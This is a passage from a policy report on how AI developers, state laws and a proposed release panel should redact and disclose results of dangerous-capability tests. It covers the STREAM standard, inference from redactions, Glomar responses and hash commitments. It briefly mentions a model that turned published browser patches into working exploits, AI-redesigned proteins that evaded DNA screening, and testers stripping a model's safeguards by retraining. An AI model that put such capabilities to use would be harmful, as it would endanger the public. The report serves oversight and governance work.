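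### A standard for reporting tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a more detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in August 2025. The team included staff of METR and SecureBio, which both reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. It consulted 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. STREAM covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It does not fully cover trials with human participants, like the invented one above.

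The standard has 28 criteria. Most concern the test itself, including who wrote the answer key, how hard the testers tried to get the model to do its best, and how human experts scored. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum.

The last five criteria come closest to what a reasoned ruling needs. A developer should state its conclusion about the risk and connect it to the evidence. It should also state what results would have changed that conclusion and, for full credit, must disclose whether it had registered its interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider. It should forecast how performance might improve, normally over the next three to six months. If it plans to release the weights, it must add a forecast for 12 to 24 months ahead, because outsiders will go on improving the model. Finally, it should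 state how long its staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed about anything important.

Very little of this would help someone intent on misuse. McCaslin and colleagues asked biosecurity experts to flag criteria that might call for sensitive details, then changed or removed those criteria. For example, STREAM calls for only an outline of the threat behind each test: the type of attacker, the type of weapon and the abilities that would worry the developer. It also calls for a brief public explanation of why the test is a suitable measure. Readers of the invented trial would have found that explanation more useful than almost anything in Tier 1.

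Developers should also publish one sample question and answer for each test, with the dangerous parts blanked out. In the standard's made-up sample, the developer removes the pathogen's name and the steps of the procedure, but tells readers roughly how many words it cut and that the question was about average in difficulty. Readers can see what kind of task it was without learning how to do it.

If a detail is too sensitive to print even in that form, the developer can leave it out without losing points. It must confirm in the report that it gave that specific detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party must provide an attestation. This is better than trusting the company, but the standard requires only an attestation "relevant to this information", which is looser than METR's four criteria for judging redactions. The developer decides what is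 sensitive, and the term covers proprietary methods as well as security risks.

STREAM also measures only how well a company reports its tests. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a company could meet the standard with badly flawed tests, as long as outsiders could see the flaws.

### What three companies left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports, published between April and June 2025, were among the most detailed available. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have been trying to meet it.

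Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so the researchers counted 23. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven, even partly.

Those figures combine the best parts of all three reports, and individual tests were usually reported in much less detail. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

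None of the companies gave a sample question, explained in enough detail how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or said what results would have changed its conclusion. They may have withheld the first two to prevent misuse, though Reed and colleagues also suggest commercial value and concern that future models might train on a published question as reasons. The third omission is harder to excuse, as is OpenAI's failure to state its threshold for gpt-oss.

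Other omissions had nothing to do with hazards, because the missing information was already public. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. One of those comparisons was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

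The format of a test can matter as much as the comparison. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, which suggests no progress, but it had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the results. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI was not hiding anything.

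All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they accept that others could reasonably grade the reports differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed, so their numbers, which describe practice in early 2025, may underrate the reports companies publish now.

### Redaction under state law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results by the time they release a new model. The law's text, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a clause on redaction.

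New York's equivalent takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Its redaction clause, in an amending bill published by the New York State Senate, matches California's almost word for word.

| | STREAM | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Security risks, proprietary methods, or anything else inappropriate to publish | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws |
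| What the developer must tell readers | That it gave the omitted details to an independent party | The character and justification of the redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit |
| Keeping the full text | No set period | Five years |
| Who outside the company reads it | The independent party, which attests | Nobody named in the clause |

Both laws allow only "necessary" redactions, but the developer initially decides what is necessary, and nobody has to review that decision. The developer must justify its redactions, so readers should at least learn whether a redaction is meant to protect a trade secret or the public. It is less clear whether the developer must explain each redaction separately, as Anthropic did in its footnotes on Claude Opus 4.6, or can give one general explanation for all of them.

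The laws require only summaries of the risk assessments, so a developer can leave out an awkward or dangerous result without using the redaction clause. It would then have no redaction to describe, just as no footnote marked the answers that Anthropic gave METR privately. A misleading summary could still be illegal, because both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

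Lawmakers in New York and California considered stronger checks and dropped them. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, summarised by Mondaq, required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, hire an independent auditor every year, and publish a summary of the audit with appropriate redactions. The final act has no audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and its redaction clause gives officials no right to the full text. California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis, but its sponsors dropped the requirement when they narrowed the bill to address opposition.

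The duty to keep the full text for five years is still useful, because an attorney general who sued a developer over a misleading report could presumably obtain the unredacted version through the court and compare the two. But officials would need some reason to suspect the report before they sued. The fines are also small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

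Without a new law, New York could restore some of the requirements it removed. The New York State Senate bill lets the state's new AI office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including a requirement that developers send the office their safety frameworks.

### What would bind a release panel

None of these rules would bind a release panel. The Forum's tiers and STREAM are voluntary, and the publishing requirements in the two state laws apply to companies that train models.

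Under the laws, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer could let a panel test a model before publishing anything. If the panel then refused the release and the developer did not offer the model in another form, the developer would never have to publish its transparency report. The panel's ruling might be the only public account of the tests. If the panel kept its reasons secret, the public would depend on the developer's version, as it long did with drugs that regulators refused to approve.

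A panel set up by a state might also have to open its files under public records law. Both states exempt reports of safety incidents and companies' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. Those exemptions do not expressly cover a release panel's test results or the sealed annex to a ruling. A legislature that created a panel would be wise to decide beforehand whether these records are exempt, since US officials faced a similar difficulty with the unclassified bird flu papers.

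The two laws restrict what state officials can publish. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on safety incidents, and New York's AI office must do so starting in 2028. Both offices must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but unlike developers, they do not have to describe or justify what they omit. A panel working under the officials' rule could be less open about its redactions than the companies it was judging.

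## What the cases share, and what redacted rulings still reveal

Pathogen reviewers, drug regulators, judges and AI companies had different reasons for secrecy, but they ran into similar problems.

| Case | Who could not read everything | Ground for secrecy | Outside check | When secrecy ends | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers | The public and most scientists | Misuse | Participants in the WHO meeting | It ended when the board reversed its advice | Officials had no workable way to reach approved readers |
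| US pathogen reviews | The public and later applicants | Misuse, applicants' plans, reviewers' safety and candour | GAO, in part | No known date | HHS hid whole reviews when misuse justified hiding only passages |
| FDA refusal letters before July 2025 | The public and investors | Commercial and personal secrets | None | Usually only if the FDA later approved the drug | Companies left out most of the FDA's criticisms |
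| Spent fuel study | The public and plant operators | Terrorism | None without a stake in the study | No known date | The regulator's rebuttal came out before the study |
| *Bank Mellat* | The bank and the public | National security | Special advocates and higher courts | No known date | The Supreme Court held a closed hearing it did not need |
| METR's work on Anthropic | The public | Misuse and commercial secrecy | METR | No known date | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from one assessment |
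| OpenAI's gpt-oss | The public and, in part, the reviewers | Misuse; no reason given for hiding the threshold | METR and others, on the tests only | No known date | OpenAI never shared the score that would have stopped the release |
| California and New York laws | The public | Trade secrets, security and public safety, among others | Nobody named | No date, though developers keep the full text for five years | Developers can omit a result without redacting anything |

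Most of these failures involved hiding more than the danger justified, or letting an interested party describe a secret document. In none of them is anyone known to have used a published explanation to do harm. This is weaker evidence for openness than it may seem, because someone who learns from a ruling how to misuse a technology has good reason to keep quiet, while companies complain about leaked trade secrets and journalists complain about withheld documents.

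HHS and Anthropic both cited private interests as well as the risk of misuse to justify redactions, and the state laws let developers do the same. Readers could seldom tell which reason explained a particular redaction. Anthropic's footnotes on Claude Opus 4.6 were the clearest attempt to tell them. Judges were the only outside reviewers who could reverse a redaction rather than just criticise it.

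Where secrecy ended, it ended because officials changed their minds or a drug won approval, not because a set date arrived. Open-ended secrecy makes sense if the information will stay dangerous, but much less sense if other people will soon discover it.

### How a redaction can inform

Suppose 10 percent of the models submitted to a release panel are dangerous. The panel redacts its rulings on 90 percent of the dangerous models. It also redacts 20 percent of the rest, perhaps to protect trade secrets.

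Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are not. The panel redacts 90 rulings on the dangerous models and 180 on the others. A reader who knows these rates and opens a redacted ruling can infer that the model has a one in three chance of being dangerous (90 out of 270), up from 10 percent before she saw the redactions. If the ruling is unredacted, her estimate falls to about 1.4 percent, because only 10 of the 730 unredacted rulings concern dangerous models.

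How much she learns from a redaction depends on the ratio between the two rates, which here is 90 to 20, or 4.5. She starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the model is dangerous, multiplies them by 4.5 and gets 1 to 2, which is the same probability of one third. If the panel redacted 9 percent of rulings on dangerous models and 2 percent of rulings on safe ones, she would see a tenth as many redactions, but each would be just as informative. Redacting every ruling in the same way makes the ratio 1 and leaves her estimate at 10 percent.

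This requires the panel to cut passages from 730 rulings that it could have published whole, so the public learns less. Even when every ruling is redacted, a reader who sees three pages missing from one and a single line from another can guess which model worried the panel more.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in databases of private records. In *Denials leak information* (2014), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim considered an auditor who answers questions about the data but refuses when an answer would breach someone's privacy. Suppose a clerk keeps the salary records of three people who all earn different amounts. A visitor asks for the highest salary, and he tells her it is £50,000. She then asks for the higher of the first two. If that is less than £50,000, the answer would reveal that the third person earns £50,000, so the clerk refuses. But the visitor knows he would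 otherwise have answered, so she learns the third salary from his refusal.

Kenthapadi and his co-authors solved this by making the auditor's refusals predictable. A refusal leaks nothing if an outsider could have predicted it from the questions and the earlier answers alone, according to lecture slides from the University of Texas. The clerk would have to refuse the second question whatever the salaries were, even when answering it would have been harmless.

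A panel that never publishes task descriptions meets this standard, because anyone can predict the omission. Removing a description only when the model did well would violate it, because a reader who knows the policy can infer the result from what is missing. The Frontier Model Forum's results-dependent tiers have the same weakness.

### What a refusal reveals anyway

Even perfectly uniform redaction can hide only which danger the panel found in a model. It can't hide that the panel refused the model, and if the panel refuses models only when it finds them dangerous, readers who trust it will conclude that this one is dangerous.

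Information theorists measure uncertainty in *bits*. One bit is the uncertainty that a yes-or-no question settles when both answers are equally likely. If a reader thinks eight possible dangers are equally likely, she needs three such questions to find the right one, because each question halves the list. If the panel refuses without naming a danger, she is therefore left with three bits of uncertainty. If the panel writes enough to narrow the list to two, she has one bit left, and if it names the danger, she has none.

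A real reader rarely starts out thinking all eight dangers are equally likely. If she gives one a 50 percent chance and divides the rest equally among the other seven, she has only about 2.4 bits of uncertainty before she reads anything specific, so the panel has less left to hide.

Bits also measure how far a reader has narrowed the possibilities, not how much harm she could do. Learning that the danger is biological might remove two bits of uncertainty without helping anyone make a weapon. But it would help the public a good deal, because people could ask whether the panel included any biologists.

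Sometimes the purpose of a disclosure is to name the danger. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai warned that its model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, which told people who defend computer systems what to prepare for. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls.

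### Neither confirming nor denying

A panel could refuse to say whether it had found a particular kind of danger. US agencies have a standard reply of this sort, the *Glomar response*, in which they refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists.

The name comes from the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine under the cover story of mining the ocean floor. After the press exposed the operation in 1975, a journalist requested the CIA's records under freedom of information law. The project's existence was still classified, so the agency answered that it could "neither confirm nor deny" having any. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the federal office that helps resolve disputes over such requests, explains that agencies ordinarily redact what a record contains, but with this reply they withhold whether it exists.

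Refusing to confirm or deny works only if an agency does it every time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) describes a hypothetical agency that receives ten requests for investigation files on different people. It truthfully answers the first nine by saying it has no records. If it then refuses to confirm or deny that it has a file on the tenth person, everyone will know it has one. Similarly, if a panel names the danger whenever it refuses a model over hacking or chemical weapons, but once declines to name it, readers may well guess that the danger is biological.

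Giving the same reply every time also makes it easier to skip the work behind it. The Department of Justice told agencies to search their files before refusing, in case the public interest in an answer outweighed the person's privacy. But OGIS writes that agencies now ordinarily issue Glomar responses without searching. A panel that put the same sentence about weapons tests in every ruling could stop running the tests without readers noticing. Someone with access to the sealed annex would have to confirm that the tests were run.

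A requester can defeat a Glomar response by showing that the agency has already officially disclosed the information. A leak does not count, and one agency's admission generally does not bind another. In July 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to Glomar responses about "upstream" surveillance, the interception of messages as they cross the internet's main cables. As the Justice Department recounts in *Project Priv Surveillance Accountability Inc v DOJ* (2025), the government had officially acknowledged upstream surveillance only by the National Security Agency. If other agencies had said whether they held records about it, they might have revealed whether they conducted it too.

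A release panel would struggle to keep such a secret if the developer were free to talk. Still, readers could doubt a disappointed developer's account unless the panel confirmed it.

Agencies may also release ordinary records while refusing to confirm or deny that they have secret ones. A panel could similarly publish its findings on a model's everyday reliability and give only its standard sentence about weapons. But if it then refused the model and the published findings didn't explain why, readers could infer that the reason concerned weapons.

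### Harmless pieces that combine

Suppose a panel tests a model for eight dangers, publishes reassuring results for six of them and refuses to allow the release. A reader can infer from the refusal and the six results that the danger is among the other two. This is the *mosaic problem*, in which pieces of information that are harmless separately become harmful when combined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the same worry when it objected to "aggregation" in the spent fuel study.

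*Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) deals with a version of this problem in databases. If everyone on the same pay grade earns the same salary, a reader can work out a woman's hidden salary from her grade and the salary of a colleague on that grade. The paper's goal is to hide as few entries as possible while ensuring "full deniability", meaning that a reader cannot rule out any possible value of the sensitive entry. A panel can't meet that standard when it refuses a model for being dangerous, because the reader can rule out "no danger".

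AI is also making such inferences cheaper. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, described an experiment in which the model GLM-5.3 was given software repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A code repair is much more precise than a paragraph in a ruling, so the result doesn't mean that a model could reconstruct a redacted annex. But a panel should no longer assume that readers will lack the time or skill to infer what was redacted.

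US officials have often used the mosaic argument in court. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* describes a case in which an appeals court allowed the government to close immigration hearings for people detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The court reasoned that terrorists might learn how to avoid detection from the evidence at the hearings, and might work out from missing evidence what investigators had not yet found. By that reasoning, the government could hardly disclose anything safely.

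David Pozen, then a Yale law student, criticised this kind of reasoning in *Sum of its parts*, a 2005 WNYC Studios radio interview. He accepted that harmless facts can become dangerous in combination, but said the argument could extend to "pretty much anything". People always combine what they read with what they already know. A critic can hardly prove that no adversary could ever use a given fact, so officials may use the argument when their other reasons for secrecy are weak. Jaffer (2010) similarly notes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world but usually appears as an argument.

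Pozen thought courts should give weight to officials' expertise but still use their own judgement. The court in the immigration case had said it could not see the mosaic, and Pozen asked why a court should be less able to see it than anyone else. He knew of only one freedom of information case in which the mosaic argument had failed. In that case, a reporter had asked for statistics on how often the FBI used search warrants without immediately telling the people it searched. The government argued that adversaries could use the figures to adjust their tactics, but the court examined the claim for itself and ordered the government to release them.

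A release panel's mosaic claims would be easier to test if somebody outside the panel could read the sealed annex. That person could ask which other pieces of information a reader might combine with a removed passage, and what the reader could learn from the combination. If the panel could not answer, it would have given no better reason for removing that passage than for removing any other.

### How approvals and refusals age

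A panel has to withhold different information in approvals and refusals. Readers can download an approved model, so the most hazardous information is specific, such as which safeguard is weak and when it fails. Those details matter less in a refusal unless other models share the weakness, and the greater danger may be revealing that such a model has a certain ability at all.

The panel's reasons for secrecy also weaken at different rates. A weakness in a published model can be exploited as long as people keep copies, although misusers may lose interest once better models appear. Concealing the ability that led to a refusal matters much less once someone else publishes a model with the same ability, because anyone can then discover it by trying that model.

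Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of simulated comparisons. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score would have raised the gap to six months.

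These estimates combine many abilities, and a panel would care more about the specific ability that led it to refuse. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from 16 October 2026, puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking and related skills. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months for cyber abilities. Neither estimate measures how long open models would take to match a closed model's help with biological weapons.

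The true gap between open and closed models may be longer than Epoch's estimate of four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and that companies with closed models do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months.

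The wait would be shorter for some refusals, because the estimates start from the best closed models. A panel ruling on open weights might refuse a model only slightly ahead of existing open ones, and a rival could match it within weeks. The estimates also describe a period without such a panel. A panel with authority over most of the world's developers might lengthen the gap, but one that covered only American companies could not stop a Chinese developer such as Z.ai.

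If a panel refuses a model because of its hacking ability, then, it may have only months before others can find out much of what it is hiding. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers have similar ones without the safeguards. Defenders therefore need the panel's details most while the panel has the best reason to keep them from everyone else. Once open models have caught up, secrecy mainly keeps the public from judging the decision.

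The panel still should not publish everything automatically after six months. An open model might match the refused one on average but lack the particular ability that worried the panel. Even if it has the ability, publishing the reasons could create an attention hazard. The panel would have to test the open models for that ability before deciding whether to publish.

A postponement can quickly become an approval. Outsiders could not download GLM-5.3 when Z.ai announced its two-week delay, but by October it was the leading open model for hacking. A panel that postpones a release should explain its decision as carefully as if it had approved the model, because readers may soon have their own copies.

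## How an AI release panel could write its rulings

Researchers have proposed some rules for what outside assessors of AI should publish. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that such a board could review particular model releases and write a policy on information hazards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would have auditors report what they examined, what they left out and why, and what they concluded. Government bodies could read a lightly redacted report, while the public would get a summary and the auditor's attestation that it was fair.

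A panel ruling on open weights also has to decide what to write when its main reason for refusing a model would be hazardous to publish. The ruling below shows one way to do this. The model is invented. The bands, deadlines and reviewer are also invented, and nobody has tested them.

> **Ruling on the weights of Larkspur 2**
>
> 1. *Outcome.* The panel refuses to let the developer publish the weights of Larkspur 2. It has not ruled on whether the developer may offer the model through its own servers.
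>
> 2. *Test.* The panel rates how much a model could help someone cause mass harm in one of four bands: slight, moderate, substantial or severe. It assumes that a skilled and well-funded attacker has retrained the model. It refuses a release if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the model belongs in the substantial or severe band, unless a model that anyone can already download is in the same band or a higher one.
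>
> 3. *Evidence.* The panel ran a trial in which 240 people without specialist training attempted harmless stand-in tasks, half of them with Larkspur 2 and half with the strongest open model. Specialists graded answers from a copy of Larkspur 2 that testers had retrained to comply with every request. The panel also repeated the two most important of the developer's own tests.
>
> 4. *Result.* The panel places Larkspur 2 in the substantial band for weapons that could kill many people and in the moderate band for attacks on computer systems.
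>
> 5. *Marginal risk.* The panel retrained and tested three leading open models in the same way. None was above the moderate band for either kind of harm.
>
> 6. *Confidence.* The panel sees about an 80 percent chance that the model belongs in the substantial band or higher for weapons, and about a 5 percent chance for computer attacks. Its main doubt is how well the stand-in tasks represent real ones. It would have allowed the release if people using Larkspur 2 had done no better than people using the open model.
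>
> 7. *Dissent.* Two of the seven members would have allowed the release. They thought success at the stand-in tasks left too many practical difficulties unsolved. The majority gave more weight to the agreement between the trial and the graded answers.
>
> 8. *Reliance on the annex.* The panel based its conclusions in paragraphs 4 to 6 partly on evidence in the sealed annex.
>
> 9. *Cuts.* To prevent misuse, the panel withholds the tasks, exact scores, model answers, retraining methods and detailed technical arguments from every ruling. It has also withheld a description of the developer's training data from this ruling to protect a trade secret. The independent reviewer has read the annex, accepts both reasons and does not think the cuts make this ruling misleading.
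>
> 10. *Review.* The reviewer will reconsider the annex in six months. Anyone may challenge a cut before then. The panel has published a code for each part of the annex so that readers can later check that nobody has changed it.

### The choices behind each line

The outcome covers only the weights. Without the second sentence, readers might assume the panel had found the model unsafe in every form, or safe on the developer's servers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of open-weight release based on demonstrated safety. A panel with the power to approve a more limited release would rule on that option in the same paragraph.

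The bands in the test stop developers from reaching a dangerous ability through a series of small steps. Suppose testers scored models from 0 to 100 and the substantial band began at 50. If the best open model scored 48 and a new one scored 52, the increase would be slight, but the panel would refuse the new model because no open model had yet reached that band. If a foreign developer then published a model that scored 53, the panel would allow the refused model, since withholding it would no longer protect many people. The panel would also have to allow any other model up to the top of the band. Narrower bands would reduce that problem but reveal more about the scores.

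The 20 percent limit comes from a judgement about how much worse a mistaken release is than a mistaken refusal. Suppose the panel considers it four times as bad. If the chance that the model is dangerous is *p*, the expected harm of releasing it is 4*p* and the expected harm of refusing it is 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is 20 percent, so the panel should refuse when *p* is higher. If it considered a mistaken release 19 times as bad, it should refuse above 5 percent. Testing cannot determine that ratio. The legislature that creates the panel would be the best body to choose it, and the panel can publish it without helping anyone build a weapon.

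The ruling needs to name the kinds of evidence because a panel can't assume a developer has run suitable tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices it proposes, and most met none.

The result has two headings, weapons and computer attacks, which every ruling would use. "Weapons" covers biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. A reader who thinks those four equally likely has two bits of uncertainty left about which type a ruling concerns. She also can't tell whether the panel included the right scientists, so the reviewer has to check that for her.

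In the paragraph on marginal risk, the panel gives the number of open models it tested but does not name them. Naming them would be harmless here, because none was above the moderate band. But if one had been in the substantial band, naming it would have pointed misusers to a model they could download immediately. If the panel named models only when the results were reassuring, readers could infer from missing names that at least one model was above the moderate band.

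The dissent is deliberately vague. The public learns that two members doubted the trial and roughly why. The list of remaining difficulties goes in the annex, where the majority and the reviewer can argue about it.

The next line follows the *Bank Mellat* rule that a judge should mark each conclusion that depends on secret evidence. The panel marks the results for weapons and computer attacks together, so that readers can't tell where the panel found the worst evidence. It also withholds the same kinds of hazardous material every time, so that readers can predict the omissions. What it withholds as trade secrets can vary from case to case, since those omissions reveal much less about how dangerous the model is. If a passage is both hazardous and a trade secret, the panel should treat it as hazardous.

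### What changes when the panel approves

If the panel had approved Larkspur 2, three of the lines would read differently:

> The developer may publish the weights of Larkspur 2 starting 30 days after this ruling. The model passes the panel's test for weapons and for computer attacks. The panel has read all the confidential evidence in the annex and found nothing that would justify a refusal.

The 30 days would give critics time to find a mistake while someone could still correct it, as Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted for pathogen research. A developer would have to meet any conditions before the period ended.

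The approval gives no bands. A model can pass because it gives little help, or because it gives substantial help that people can already get elsewhere. If the panel published "substantial" beside an approved model, it would direct the people it worries about to that model. If it published the band only for models that give little help, readers could infer that the others give more. The panel would have to leave out the exact chances and the comparison with open models for the same reason.

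This form of approval gives the public less evidence, though some of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted more evidence for a claim that a model can't do something dangerous. The panel could withhold the bands only for weapons and publish them for computer attacks, where many people have systems to defend and could use the warning. It would have to make that choice in advance for all its approvals.

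Risk also accumulates across approvals. If a panel approved ten models and each had an independent 10 percent chance of belonging in a dangerous band, the chance that at least one did would be about 65 percent. Even if each ruling is reasonable, the public should know how much total risk the panel has accepted.

### Proving that nobody has changed the annex

Someone who reads the annex years later needs to know that it is the text the panel relied on. The panel can provide for this by publishing a *hash commitment*, a short code of fixed length that a standard program computes from a secret document of any length. Changing a single comma in the document produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the code or to write a second document with the same code.

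The panel would compute the code from the annex and publish it with the ruling. When the panel released the annex, anyone could run the same program on the text and check that the codes matched. Kalzumeus, a software blog, explains that the original code must be somewhere nobody can edit it. Otherwise the panel could change both the annex and the code.

But a short secret is easy to guess. Suppose the panel commits to the sentence "The threshold is 35 percent." An outsider who guesses the wording can try every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one produces the panel's code. The panel prevents this by adding a long random value to the file before computing the code. If the value is 256 bits long, the outsider would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for each guess, far more than any computer could manage. The panel reveals the random value along with the text.

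The method may be most useful for thresholds, which outsiders could not confirm in the case of gpt-oss. If a panel published a commitment to its exact thresholds before testing, it could keep them secret from developers and still prove later that it had not changed them.

Anthropic has used hash commitments on a large scale for software flaws. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic published hash commitments to the details of undisclosed flaws in April 2026, when developers had repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic opened a public ledger in May. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) gives the first total as 1,596 flaws reported across 281 software projects. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, knew of repairs to 629, and listed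 7,349 commitments, including some for flaws it had yet to report (Anthropic, 2026).

The public sees only the code and a date until Anthropic notifies the project's maintainers. Anthropic then adds its estimate of the flaw's severity, and it names the project and the type of flaw only when the confidentiality period ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each file, including a description, the steps for reproducing the flaw and a code for the demonstration attack. The list does not include a random value. This probably matters little for a long technical description, which an outsider could hardly guess word for word, but it would matter much more for a threshold or a one-line finding, which are easier to guess.

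The date is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic takes it from its own records and says it can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the code. An outsider can rely only on the day the code became public, preferably confirmed by someone who kept a copy. If Anthropic edits a file, it adds a new commitment and marks the old one as withdrawn. This handles corrections honestly because the withdrawn codes stay visible. A body that did not list all its commitments in one place could prepare several versions of a document and later reveal whichever suited it.

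A hash commitment can't show that the annex is true or complete, or that the panel was right to withhold it. It also doesn't force anyone to publish. In June, Patrick Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten flaws were still undisclosed after Anthropic's 90-day limit, and that 168 more were due to pass it within a month. Anthropic has since published details of dozens of flaws, but its hash commitments alone didn't oblige it to.

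If the panel releases only part of an annex, the public also can't check that part against a code for the whole annex. The panel should therefore commit to each part separately, with a different random value for each.

### Announcing a case before explaining it

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, publishes some facts about a flaw before it is safe to publish the rest. It normally gives the developer 90 days to repair the flaw. If the developer meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the repair, so that users have time to install it.

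In July 2025, Tim Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Google Project Zero would also publish a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice lists the developer, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Companies that build on the product can then ask about a repair they might not otherwise hear about for months. The trial was still running in November 2026, when a typical entry in the team's register listed Apple, a part of its macOS software, and a deadline in January.

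Willis expected the notices to draw more public attention to unrepaired flaws, but said they would not help attackers, because they contain no technical details. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had mixed feelings about the change. Attackers do learn from a notice which product has a flaw worth looking for. But the hint is small, because the team publishes a notice in the same form for every flaw, and most large products have flaws anyway.

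A release panel could publish a notice in a public register when it opens a case, naming the developer and the model and giving the date by which it expects to rule. The register would also show if the developer withdrew, whereas METR allowed companies to leave its four-company study without the public knowing. The panel would add the outcome as soon as it had decided, and the reasons within a fixed time. If developers object that the notice would reveal an unannounced product, the panel could use a code name until the developer announced the model or the case closed.

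Project Zero's deadline for publishing the details of a flaw would not suit open weights. The deadline is meant to give developers time to repair the flaw, but repairs never reach copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

### Letting approved readers see the data

The plan for the bird flu papers failed because nobody had a system for giving the details to approved readers. Researchers at Microsoft built one for a paper that *Science* published in October 2025. They had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA manufacturers' screening software missed them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they spent ten months working confidentially with manufacturers, biosecurity organisations and officials to improve the software, and published only after manufacturers had widely adopted the improvements.

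The paper could still have helped someone evade screening. The researchers consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, who disagreed about what to publish. Some wanted everything released so that other scientists could repeat the work, while others wanted restraint. The researchers then sorted the data and code into tiers by hazard and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. A scientist who wants access must say who she is, where she works and what she wants the data for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve the request, and she must sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before she gets anything.

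The agreement also provides for releasing material once the risk has subsided, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. According to Microsoft, no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

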